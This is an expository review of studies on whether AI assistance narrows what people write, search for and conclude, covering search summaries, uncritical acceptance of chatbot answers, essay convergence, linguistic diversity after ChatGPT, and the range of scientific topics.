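Since writers stay close to the first idea they receive, an obvious remedy is to think before asking the AI. A writer who has already sketched a plot can use the AI to improve it. De Rooij and Biskjaer also recommend looking for workflows that don't encourage early convergence. Doshi and Hauser did not test whether thinking first helps, because they offered the ideas at the start. They suggest that future research look at writers who use AI to revise a draft.

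Asking for more ideas with the same request is not enough to make them varied. Varying the request may help more, but when *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts designed to move models away from obvious answers, the benefit was mostly limited to individual ideas. More specific briefs, keywords and instructions made those ideas more novel, but different models' solutions still resembled one another, and most involved digital technology. A company that used such prompts would get more unusual proposals, but its competitors might get similar ones.

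*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) recommends giving people AI collaborators with different personas. This could restore some of the different starting points that people lose when they all use the same AI tool by default. However, the personas would have to differ in substance. When Kim and colleagues gave models the positions and biographies of different writers, the models still mostly gave the same reasons.

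Changing what the AI suggests has better experimental support, and it would not require writers to do anything differently. Padmakumar and He's writers accepted as much text from GPT-3 as from InstructGPT, but the essays written with GPT-3 did not become measurably more alike. GPT-3 is obsolete, but a developer could aim for the same result by having a current model offer suggestions that differ more from one another.

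The chains run by Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that groups could also add AI ideas to a discussion once people begin to repeat one another. The benefit in those chains came from mixing the AI's ideas with people's own. A team that began by asking the AI for a list of ideas would be more like Doshi and Hauser's writers, who all started from similar ones.

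## Whether people stop at the first acceptable answer

The experiments on stories and essays tested what people produce with AI. Many people use it only to find something out, and the concern is that they accept a narrower range of answers. If they do, we would expect them to open fewer sources, ask for fewer alternatives, edit AI drafts lightly and miss wrong answers. None of these signs is enough on its own to show this. For example, someone who reads that a shop closes at six and then closes the browser has opened no sources, but has lost nothing if the answer is right.

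### Clicks after an AI summary

Google places an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many results pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with a summary than after visiting one without (26% compared with 16%), although Pew counted leaving the browser for five seconds as ending a session.

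Google tends to show summaries for questions and longer searches, so pages with and without summaries also differ in the searches that produce them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the data, controlling for the type of search and each person's habits. The difference in clicks remained, but they caution that this kind of data can't establish the cause.

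Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the cause with a field experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States to use a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

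When Google produced a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries were hidden. With the summary visible, 72% of searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% when it was hidden. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that produced no summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen revised their estimate of the fall in clicks from 38% to 39.8%.

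AI summaries therefore make people open fewer sources. But both groups were equally satisfied with Google and found information equally easily. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries brought no measurable benefit to users. People in both groups may instead have searched until they had a good-enough answer, with the summary changing only where they found it. The experiment didn't test whether those answers were correct or how much they differed from person to person.

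The remaining 295 participants had all their searches redirected to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. They clicked even fewer outside links, 0.36 per search compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google. Many removed the extension or bypassed it, and those who stayed were less satisfied than the other groups. The dropouts make the click figures unreliable, but they also show that people don't accept every AI interface.

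Demand for alternatives is also hard to measure from chat logs, such as those from AI Mode, because a follow-up message may ask a new question, refine the old one or just say thank you. Agarwal and Sen therefore counted each conversation as one search. To learn how often people reject a first answer, researchers would have to separate requests for a different answer from other messages.

### Browsing after people adopt chatbots

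Chatbot users don't necessarily visit fewer websites overall. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,394 people who started using a chatbot regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. They visited a larger number of different websites each week after they started, even allowing for how much they browsed.

The results were more mixed in a second sample, of 226 Chrome users. Chatbot users visited an average of about 21 different sites in browsing sessions that combined a chatbot with a search engine, 17 in sessions with only a search engine and 6 in sessions with only a chatbot. When Gholami and colleagues controlled for session length and differences between people, they could no longer detect a gap between chatbot-only and search-only sessions. However, if chatbots let people stop sooner, shorter sessions are part of the effect, and controlling for length removes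 that part.

Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that people may also start using a chatbot when they face a complicated task, such as planning a move, that would have taken them to more websites anyway. Their counts include everything people did in a session, and search sessions typically lasted almost two hours, so we can't tell how many sources anyone consulted about a particular question.

One of their results counts against the idea that chatbots simply narrow the range of sources people use. People's visits to other websites were spread over more sites after they used a chatbot than after a search. Chatbots also led people to outside sites about as often as search engines did.

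### Learning from a summary or from web pages

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who learned about a topic from AI summaries or from web search. In a typical task, they then wrote advice for a friend. In an article about the research, Melumad explains that those who used AI tended to develop shallower knowledge. They felt they had learned less, put in less effort when writing, and gave shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts.

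Briefly's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* reports that participants who used AI could ask as many questions as they liked, so they had stopped at an answer that left them feeling less informed than people who used web search. Missing information doesn't fully explain this result, because it also appeared when both groups saw the same core facts. Melumad and Yun explain that people using web search have to find and combine sources themselves, while a summary does this for them.

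infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians, reports that 1,501 evaluators judged the advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. They found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

The participants had little reason to keep looking, because their pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. PsyPost points out that people with a personal stake might behave differently, although the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered to the participants. The experiments are also better evidence of shallow learning than of a narrower range of answers. Generic advice probably resembles other people's advice, but a short, generic answer can still recommend something unusual.

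### Accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people accept AI answers without checking them. The paper uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Across three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

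In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. Participants opened the chat for slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers to 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

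In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The table shows how often people answered correctly and how often they rejected a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. The middle columns include questions where people could use the chatbot but didn't open it.

| | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Wrong AI answers rejected |
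|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Third, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. In the first experiment, wrong AI answers reduced accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If they affected only the 53% of cases in which people opened the chat, accuracy in those cases fell by about 27 points. That would mean that in roughly a third of the cases where people accepted a wrong answer, they would otherwise have answered correctly.

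Accepting the chatbot's answers also improved accuracy on average. Because the chatbot was right about half the time, people with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for those without it. At the same rates of use and acceptance, access would have improved accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. The threshold was higher for people with rewards and feedback, at about 53%, because they did better on their own. A chatbot that usually gets such puzzles right would be well above both thresholds.

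Shaw and Nave acknowledge that relying on a more accurate system can be sensible, but their participants had no good way to know how accurate this one was, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when it gave them more wrong answers. Shaw says AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). A related experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

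Participants rejected wrong answers more than twice as often when they received rewards and feedback, so people can check more carefully when they have a reason to. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which also showed participants that the chatbot made mistakes. Real users seldom get such prompt correction, and someone who gets bad pension advice from a chatbot may not find out for decades.

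Being in a hurry didn't make people more willing to accept wrong answers. In the second experiment, with 485 participants, people still used the chatbot for about half of the questions when they had a 30-second limit. Those who consulted it followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. Typing a question takes time, so a strict limit may have discouraged people from using the chatbot.

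All these questions have one correct answer, so the experiments test how well people catch mistakes but can't show whether they overlook other acceptable answers. Testing that would require tasks where people can reasonably give different answers.

### What writers accept from a draft

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly selected 55 people to have access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without AI. Of those with access, 28 used it to generate less than 40% of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write any of the essay. The other 27 relied on it more heavily.

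The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. This is close to what Simon meant by satisficing, since they could see what the essay lacked and still found it acceptable. They also reported struggling about as much with the writing, so it isn't clear that they saved any effort.

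Heavy AI users' essays were also more alike in content. The share that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher than among essays written without AI. Essays by people who used AI lightly, for example to look things up or get advice, resembled those written without it.

Participants were randomly given access to the AI, but they chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The experiment therefore can't establish how much of the difference the AI caused. About half of those with access wrote most of the text themselves, which suggests that access alone doesn't make everyone accept a default essay.

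Abdulhai and colleagues also tested what happens when people ask only for corrections. They gave three models 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021, along with feedback from human experts. The models changed far more of the wording than the students had when revising their own drafts, and sometimes changed the argument. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for the cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku returned a version in which the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but America was still not ready.

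A writer who reread that sentence would probably notice that it no longer made sense. The students never saw these revisions, so we don't know how many they would have accepted. Padmakumar and He's writers accepted most suggestions but could still edit the text afterwards, so a study of editing needs to record both whether writers accept a suggestion and whether they leave it unchanged.

### Search users also stopped early

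People weren't thorough researchers before AI summaries arrived. In Pew's data, around two thirds of Google searches ended with the user searching again or leaving Google without clicking a result, and most of those searches had no AI summary. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54% of the affected searches led to no outside click even when the extension hid the summaries. In the other 46%, people made an average of 1.3 clicks, about the same as people who clicked despite seeing a summary. When the extension hid a summary from the top of the page, about half of the clicks on ranked results went to the first result and about four fifths went to the first three.

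The usual alternative to an AI summary is therefore one web page, or the short descriptions on the results page, rather than a careful comparison of ten sources. For an individual, the summary may even draw on more sources, since Pew found that 88% of summaries cited at least three. Summaries relied on the most popular sites about as much as standard results did, with Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit making up 15% of the sources in summaries and 17% in standard results.

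An AI summary can expose each reader to more sources and still leave fewer differences between readers. If the shares of clicks in the experiment applied to every search, two people who each clicked a ranked result for the same search would choose the same page about a third of the time. If both instead stop at the same AI summary, they have read the same answer. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out that Google used to choose which sources to show, but users chose what to read and whom to trust.

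The sources may also become more alike. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* describes simulations in which the company Graphite turned AI answers into web articles and gave them back to AI search tools as sources. The tools became more likely to repeat the same recommendations. Graphite sells advice on how to appear in AI search results, and its simulations don't show that this is happening on the real web. If it did, opening more sources would do less to broaden what people read.

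### When sensible choices still narrow the range

The range of answers can shrink even when people are sensibly saving effort, as with Ben's wedding speech in the model by Castro and colleagues. Evidence that people accept defaults for good reasons therefore doesn't rule out this narrowing.

Researchers could test whether people are saving effort sensibly by varying how accurate the AI is, how much a mistake matters and how hard the answer is to check. Sensible users should check more when errors are likely or serious, and less when checking takes a lot of work. Shaw and Nave's third experiment provides part of this evidence, since people rejected more wrong answers when they received rewards and feedback.

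Narrowing requires a different test, on a question with many good answers. Suppose researchers ask 300 people planning a weekend away what they enjoy, randomly give each person an AI recommendation, a list of links or both, and record which trip they choose. They then show everyone a wide selection of trips and let them switch at no cost. If the people who saw the AI's recommendation choose more similar trips than those who saw only links, although their tastes are just as varied, the range of choices has narrowed. If many of them then switch, the recommendation also kept them from a trip they would have preferred.

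None of these studies combines the two tests. Agarwal and Sen randomised what people saw but recorded clicks rather than decisions. Melumad and Yun examined the advice people wrote but did not compare it with what each person would have chosen from a full set of options. Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays on an open question became more alike, but the heavy users were self-selected.

Agarwal and Sen's method could supply much of the missing evidence. Their extension already hides summaries at random during everyday searches, without most people noticing. Researchers could also ask participants which product they bought, which restaurant they chose or what they concluded, and measure whether summaries make participants' answers more alike.

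## What has changed in real writing since chatbots arrived

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and researchers have since compared millions of texts from before and after that date. Unlike short experiments, these comparisons cover years of writing that people did for their own reasons. But other things also changed in those years. Forums gained and lost members, conferences changed their length limits, and whole fields turned to new subjects, often AI itself.

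Researchers also seldom know who used AI. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) looks for changes in the novelty of published articles, but acknowledges that it can't show AI caused the shift because it didn't observe AI use.

Researchers can estimate AI use by looking for sudden changes in vocabulary. Trott's *Language models and language change* describes a method that projects a word's earlier trend forward and compares the projection with the word's actual frequency. If "underscores" was on course to appear 10 times in every 10,000 abstracts but appears 60 times, the excess is 50. Dmitry Kobak's team looked for such changes in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that AI had helped to write or edit one in seven papers published in 2024, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *The article writing style of ChatGPT*.

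Such methods can show that AI use is spreading, but not that texts are becoming more alike. Two abstracts that both contain "underscores" can still differ in everything else. As the false results on Reddit and Stack Exchange showed, a change in text length can be mistaken for convergence.

### Stories, local news and research abstracts

The widest-ranging study of writing style, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. It appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Zhivar Sourati also led the opinion article that set out the case for concern.

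Three of the datasets include texts from both before and after ChatGPT's release: 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for fiction, 379,583 articles from the American local news site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. For each text, the researchers calculated five measures of complexity, such as the proportion of different words, the number of words used only once and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated how much each measure varied between texts in the same month, and averaged the results. A fall in this variance means the texts have become more alike in complexity.

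To look for a break, they fitted the equation

variance = starting level + a × months + b × (1 after the launch, 0 before) + c × months since the launch

Here a is the existing trend, b is any sudden change at the launch and c is any change in the trend afterwards. The results differed between the datasets:

| Texts | Trend before ChatGPT | Sudden change at launch | Trend after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
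| Research abstracts | Falling | None detected | Fell almost three times as fast |
| Local news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Turned downwards |
| Reddit stories | None detected | None detected | Turned downwards |

Sourati and colleagues conclude that there was both an immediate shock and a sustained effect, but only the news articles show an immediate drop in variance. That drop is also the hardest to attribute to AI, because few local reporters are likely to have adopted ChatGPT in its first weeks. A detector program's monthly estimates of how many articles AI had written did not help predict later changes in variance.

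The estimates helped predict later variance for the abstracts and the Reddit stories. But the Reddit test used the previous 20 months of both AI use and variance as predictors, which meant estimating 41 coefficients from only 62 months of data. With so little data, the result could easily fail to hold in later years.

Length is a more serious problem. The researchers excluded Reddit texts under 200 words but describe no other adjustment for length in their methods. Some of the complexity measures change with length, so if stories once ranged from 200 to 4,000 words and later mostly ran from 600 to 1,000, the variance in complexity would fall even if nobody's style had changed. A length placebo like Liu and Shu's would show how much of the decline this explains.

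### What a chatbot removes when it polishes a text

In the second part of the study, Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. They used twelve neutral prompts, such as requests to rephrase the text or make it more readable. Each rewrite had the same author and subject as its original, so changes over time in who was writing or what was in the news couldn't affect the comparison.

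Rewriting usually made the texts more alike in complexity, with statistically significant falls in variance mostly between 21% and 50%. The table shows the approximate change for two of the requests:

| Model | Abstracts, rephrased | Abstracts, grammar improved | Stories, rephrased | Stories, grammar improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
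| Llama 3 | −29% | +23% | −50% | −24% |

Llama 3 made the abstracts more varied when asked to improve their grammar, so polishing doesn't always reduce variety. The 16% fall for Gemini Pro's rephrased stories could also be due to chance. All three models are several generations old, and nobody checked or edited the rewritten texts, whereas a real writer might.

The rewritten texts largely kept their original content. Across all the datasets, the embeddings of the original and rewritten versions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in 87% of cases. This comparison doesn't show whether different people's texts became more alike in content, and it could miss a small edit that reverses an argument, like the one in the student's essay about self-driving cars.

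Four other datasets paired texts with information about their writers. The texts were speeches in the US Congress, student essays, written reactions to news articles and Facebook posts. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as gender, age group, party and personality from the original texts, then tested them on the rewritten versions. The average score fell by about 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

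The classifiers were not much better than guessing to begin with, so a small drop in their scores removed a sizeable share of their advantage. For gender, guessing would score about 0.50, and the classifiers' score fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Rewriting removed between about a third and a half of the advantage over guessing for five of the six kinds of trait, and about 85% of it for age group.

Some of the lost information may still be there in another form. The classifiers were trained only on original texts, so they could miss a trait that the rewritten text expressed in different words. They also labelled writers as older, male or Democrats too often. Classifiers trained on rewritten texts might recover some of the lost information, but anyone who relies on the old cues would get misleading results.

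A final analysis looked at individual cues. Women's greater use of negative-emotion words largely disappeared, with the effect size falling from 0.25 to 0.09, but the link between neuroticism and such words remained. Sourati and colleagues also list the link between extraversion and pronouns among those that weakened, but that correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055, a small change that crossed the threshold for statistical significance.

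### Forty-four years of conference papers

In contrast to Sourati and colleagues' study, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) concludes that writing did not homogenise at CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. The researchers analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from all 44 of its proceedings between 1982 and 2026, and took much more care over length than Sourati and colleagues did.

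One study compared papers from 2021–2023 with those from 2024–2026, the first that authors could have written with widely available AI tools. It measured variety of vocabulary using MTLD, which is based on how far a text runs before its words begin to repeat. In the first 1,500 words of each paper, MTLD rose by 18.9%, more than in any earlier three-year period. Sentence lengths varied as much as before.

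Richer vocabulary is weaker evidence against homogenisation than Kosch and colleagues suggest, because MTLD measures the variety of words within a single paper, not across papers. If a chatbot gave every author the same fifty new words, each paper's vocabulary would become richer while the papers became more alike. Sourati and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which average complexity rose while the differences between texts shrank.

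They also tested for homogenisation directly. They drew 25 papers from each year, cut each to its first 2,000 words and calculated the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers. That share was between 0.37% and 0.41% in the decade before 2021. It rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025, then fell back to 0.39% in 2026.

This was an increase of about a tenth. It began three years too early for AI to have started it, and it disappeared in 2026, when AI use was presumably at its highest. The publisher's copyright notice had produced an apparent decline in shared phrases in an earlier version of the analysis, because the software counted the notice as part of the papers. In 2020 the notice appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled.

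The style of CHI papers did change in other ways. Given one paper from before 2024 and one from after, a program that looked only at function words, such as "of", "across" and "while", could tell which was later about 86% of the time, compared with 58% for an arbitrary division at 2014. These words have little to do with a paper's subject, so the difference isn't just a result of more research on AI.

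Words also became longer and the text harder to read, but the trends in these measures are estimated to have shifted in 2021 or 2022. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, but Kosch and colleagues found a similar increase in word length among short and long papers, so paper length is an unlikely explanation. They think AI accelerated a change already under way, but acknowledge they can't separate its effect from the conference's rapid growth and the arrival of new authors.

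*Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) found a later shift in journal abstracts. Changes in complexity became statistically detectable in 2024, but most disappeared when the researchers counted 2023 as part of the AI period. They suggest that slow adoption and publication delays explain the lag. Abstract length stayed stable, so it is unlikely to have caused the changes.

### Words that come and go

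Some of the best-known signs of AI writing have faded. In CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. Both words became about as common in papers that never mentioned language models, so the increases didn't come only from quoting chatbots. Using a 2024 list of AI-favoured words would therefore underestimate AI use in 2026.

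Chatbots may also add words to a field's vocabulary. Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* reports that the vocabulary of papers in three disciplines grew from about 8,000 different words to 12,000 within months of ChatGPT's arrival, after nine stable years. This count also rises when researchers write more or longer papers, so the comparison needs to control for the amount of text.

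The change extends beyond text that people could have pasted from a chatbot. Kosch and colleagues cite research by Yakura and others, who found AI-favoured words becoming more common in spontaneous academic speech on podcasts. Yakura's team estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, a comparison series built to match the actual trend before ChatGPT's release. This is stronger evidence of ChatGPT's influence than a before-and-after comparison, but a few shared words don't make people's speech as a whole more alike.

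### Comparisons between groups of writers

Another way to separate the effect of AI from other changes is to compare groups over the same years. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) does this for physicists who are not native English speakers, using the writing program Grammarly to assess their abstracts. Its difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest.

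Suppose non-native speakers' scores rise from 70 to 80 after ChatGPT's release, while native speakers' scores rise from 85 to 87. The estimated effect is 10 − 2 = 8 points. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. If native speakers also use ChatGPT, the subtraction removes part of its effect too.

The study found that non-native speakers' English improved and their style changed after the release, with no significant differences in the years before. In the made-up example, the gap between the groups shrinks from 15 points to 7, so their writing has become more alike. Many of the differences lost in such a case may be errors that made good research harder to read.

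*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares social and behavioural scientists it classifies as AI-assisted writers with similar authors it does not classify that way. It measures vocabulary diversity using MTLD, which is designed to be stable across text lengths. The two groups' vocabulary developed similarly before ChatGPT and was nearly identical in 2022, which makes them a reasonable match. But the classification relies on what they published after ChatGPT arrived, so the way the researchers formed the groups may explain some of any later difference in style.

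The study also estimates that AI assistance raised authors' output by about 12% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. This could change the literature even if nobody else's style changes. If authors who wrote 30% of the papers published 68% more while everyone else's output stayed the same, their share would rise to 42%, and any style they had in common would become more prominent.

### Whether ideas have narrowed too

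There is less evidence about ideas than about style, and it is more divided. On the contest site Kaggle, programs became more alike in syntax but their approaches did not narrow to a comparable degree, although that result does not control for length. The studies of Reddit and Stack Exchange that do control for length also found little sign that content converged after ChatGPT's release.

The strongest evidence of narrowing comes from university application essays. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* compares essays by 372,793 applicants to four US universities from before and after ChatGPT. The later essays used more varied words, but the ideas within each essay were less diverse and the essays' themes were less distinct from one another.

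The shifts were especially large among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities, possibly because chatbots gave more help to students who previously had less. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) points out that students without access to tutors and essay coaches may use these tools instead.

A US Supreme Court decision is another plausible reason. In June 2023 the court ended race-conscious admissions but allowed universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. This gave many minority applicants a new reason to write about the same subject, whether or not they used AI. An earlier version of *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* reports that its checks ruled out existing trends and the pandemic as explanations, but neither check would rule out the court's decision. Application essays usually have a word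 limit, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of a length error.

A controlled experiment in the same study also found more varied words and more similar ideas when people used AI. Like other laboratory experiments, it shows that AI can cause this pattern, but it doesn't show how much of the change in real essays was due to AI.

The applicants had good reason to stand out, but competition alone evidently didn't keep their essays distinct. This may be because applicants rarely see one another's essays and can't tell which themes have become common. Kaggle contestants, by contrast, receive a score for each entry, so they soon learn whether a different approach works. The essay study also found that richer vocabulary made the later essays seem more creative, even though their ideas were more alike. An admissions officer who judges essays one at a time could reward the richer vocabulary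 without noticing how much the themes have converged.

### The range of topics in science

Researchers may also narrow the range of subjects they study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined this across 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The team used expert judgements and a language model to identify which papers used AI. This step had an accuracy of 0.875, where 1 is perfect, according to *Study says AI narrows research focus* (Zou, 2026).

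Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who did not. But the range of topics was 4.63% smaller, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

These figures are little evidence about chatbots, because Hao and colleagues define AI much more broadly. e-mc2.gr's *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* reports that the study covers machine learning from 1980, deep learning from 2016 and generative AI only from 2023. An astronomer who trained a program to sort galaxies in 2010 would count as an AI user, although no chatbot suggested the topic. If that astronomer's field is crowded, it may be because sorting programs need large collections of images, which only some fields have.

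It is also unclear whether science as a whole has narrowed. The University of Chicago writes that AI shrinks the range of topics studied overall, while Zou attributes the 4.63% figure to research that uses AI. A set of papers that use AI can cover fewer topics than a set of other papers without anyone abandoning a topic. If biologists publish a thousand extra papers on protein structure and continue all their other work, the total range stays the same. It shrinks only if the papers that use AI draw people, money or attention away from other subjects.

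The large career advantages make such a shift plausible, since a young scientist might reasonably choose a problem that suits AI. But AI may not have caused those advantages, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may have been more likely to adopt it. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth argues for looking at the system in which scientists work, comparing it to a toll road where asking why the tollbooth is there matters more than asking how to build more lanes. If universities and funders reward the number of papers published, scientists have a reason to prefer the topics that produce papers fastest, with or without AI.

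Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about language models. In three large collections of preprints, they found that scientists who used these models produced more papers and discovered a more diverse range of earlier research. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots send everyone to the same few sources. But researchers who read more widely may still choose to work on the same few problems, especially if those problems win grants.

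## Whether the shared answers are mediocre

Application essays can converge on a few themes and still be well written. Researchers who look at the average answer may reach a different conclusion about whether quality has fallen than those who look at the best one.

Suppose 100 people each design a toy, and judges score the designs on a scale with no upper limit. Without AI, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. With AI, the average rises to 7 but the standard deviation falls to 0.5. If the scores are independent of one another, the expected score of the best design is

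expected best = average + k × standard deviation

where k depends only on the number of designs. It is 0 for a single design, about 0.56 for two and about 2.51 for a hundred.

| Number of designs | Expected best without AI | Expected best with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 8.3 |

The typical design is better with AI, but when each group makes three or more designs, the best one made without AI scores higher on average than the best one made with it. If each group makes 100, about 13 of the designs made without AI would beat the best one made with AI. If a shared default makes the AI-assisted designs succeed or fail together, the best of them will tend to score even lower, because 100 near-copies amount to only a few separate attempts.

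The average quality of answers matters most when each person uses their own answer. A tenant writing to a landlord gains nothing if a stranger's letter is brilliant. The best answer matters most when many people can share it, as with a vaccine, a proof or a novel, provided that somebody can recognise it as the best. For drug doses, the worst answer matters most, so a narrow spread is a great advantage. In the example, the lowest of 100 scores would be about 5.7 with AI and 1.0 without it.

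A narrower spread doesn't always lower the best score. If AI raised every score below 7 to 7 and left the others alone, the average would rise to 7.4 and the expected best would still be 11. The best score also falls less if some people keep working without AI, since the expected best score among ten of them is 9.1. Similar scores also don't imply similar ideas, because a hundred toys could all score 7 and have nothing in common.

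### Who gains most from AI help

In an early experiment, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave some of 444 college-educated professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), access raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the top third. It also cut the time they took by about 0.83 standard deviations, and weaker performers gained more. In the 2026 study's own randomised experiment, AI also improved everyone's performance, and people with less education benefited most. People who relied heavily on AI tended to do well even if they engaged little with the task.

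*Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews several other cases in which AI narrowed the gap between workers. Inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. An AI customer-support assistant trained on successful agents' conversations passed on their methods to novices, whose productivity rose most. In such cases the AI either supplied expertise that weaker workers lacked or did a task it could do reliably.

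The effect on the strongest workers is less clear. In a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI improved service quality among the weakest customer-service agents and significantly reduced it among the best. This resembles the toy example, where the spread narrows from both ends. But *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes an experiment in which an OpenAI reasoning model produced a larger improvement in the work of law students with lower grades and did not harm the work of those with higher grades. Doshi and Hauser's most creative writers likewise gained almost nothing in novelty, while the less creative ones caught up.

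AI can also widen the gap between strong and weak performers. Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs in Kenya open-ended AI advice, and the entrepreneurs had to decide which of it to follow. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) reports that previously strong performers did better with the advice and weak ones did worse. *Verified, not generated* cites an experiment with consultants in which AI narrowed the gap on tasks within its ability, but made correct answers less likely on a task beyond it. Whether AI narrows the gap therefore seems to depend on whether it is good enough for weaker workers to follow safely.

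### Does AI output regress towards the mean?

Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, argue that AI output inevitably varies less than the reality it represents. They call this "regression towards the mean", though in statistics the phrase usually describes how people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average next time.

In one study, researchers asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans in a long-running survey. When it had only each person's age, race and gender, its predictions varied much less than the real incomes. Adding people's occupations, and then their earlier incomes, restored much of the variation.

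A small example shows why. Two shop assistants earn $20,000 and $30,000, and two lawyers earn $90,000 and $110,000. A model with no information about them does best by predicting the average, $62,500, for all four, so its predictions have no variance. If it is given their occupations, it can predict $25,000 for each shop assistant and $100,000 for each lawyer. These predictions have 96% of the variance of the real incomes, missing only the differences within each occupation.

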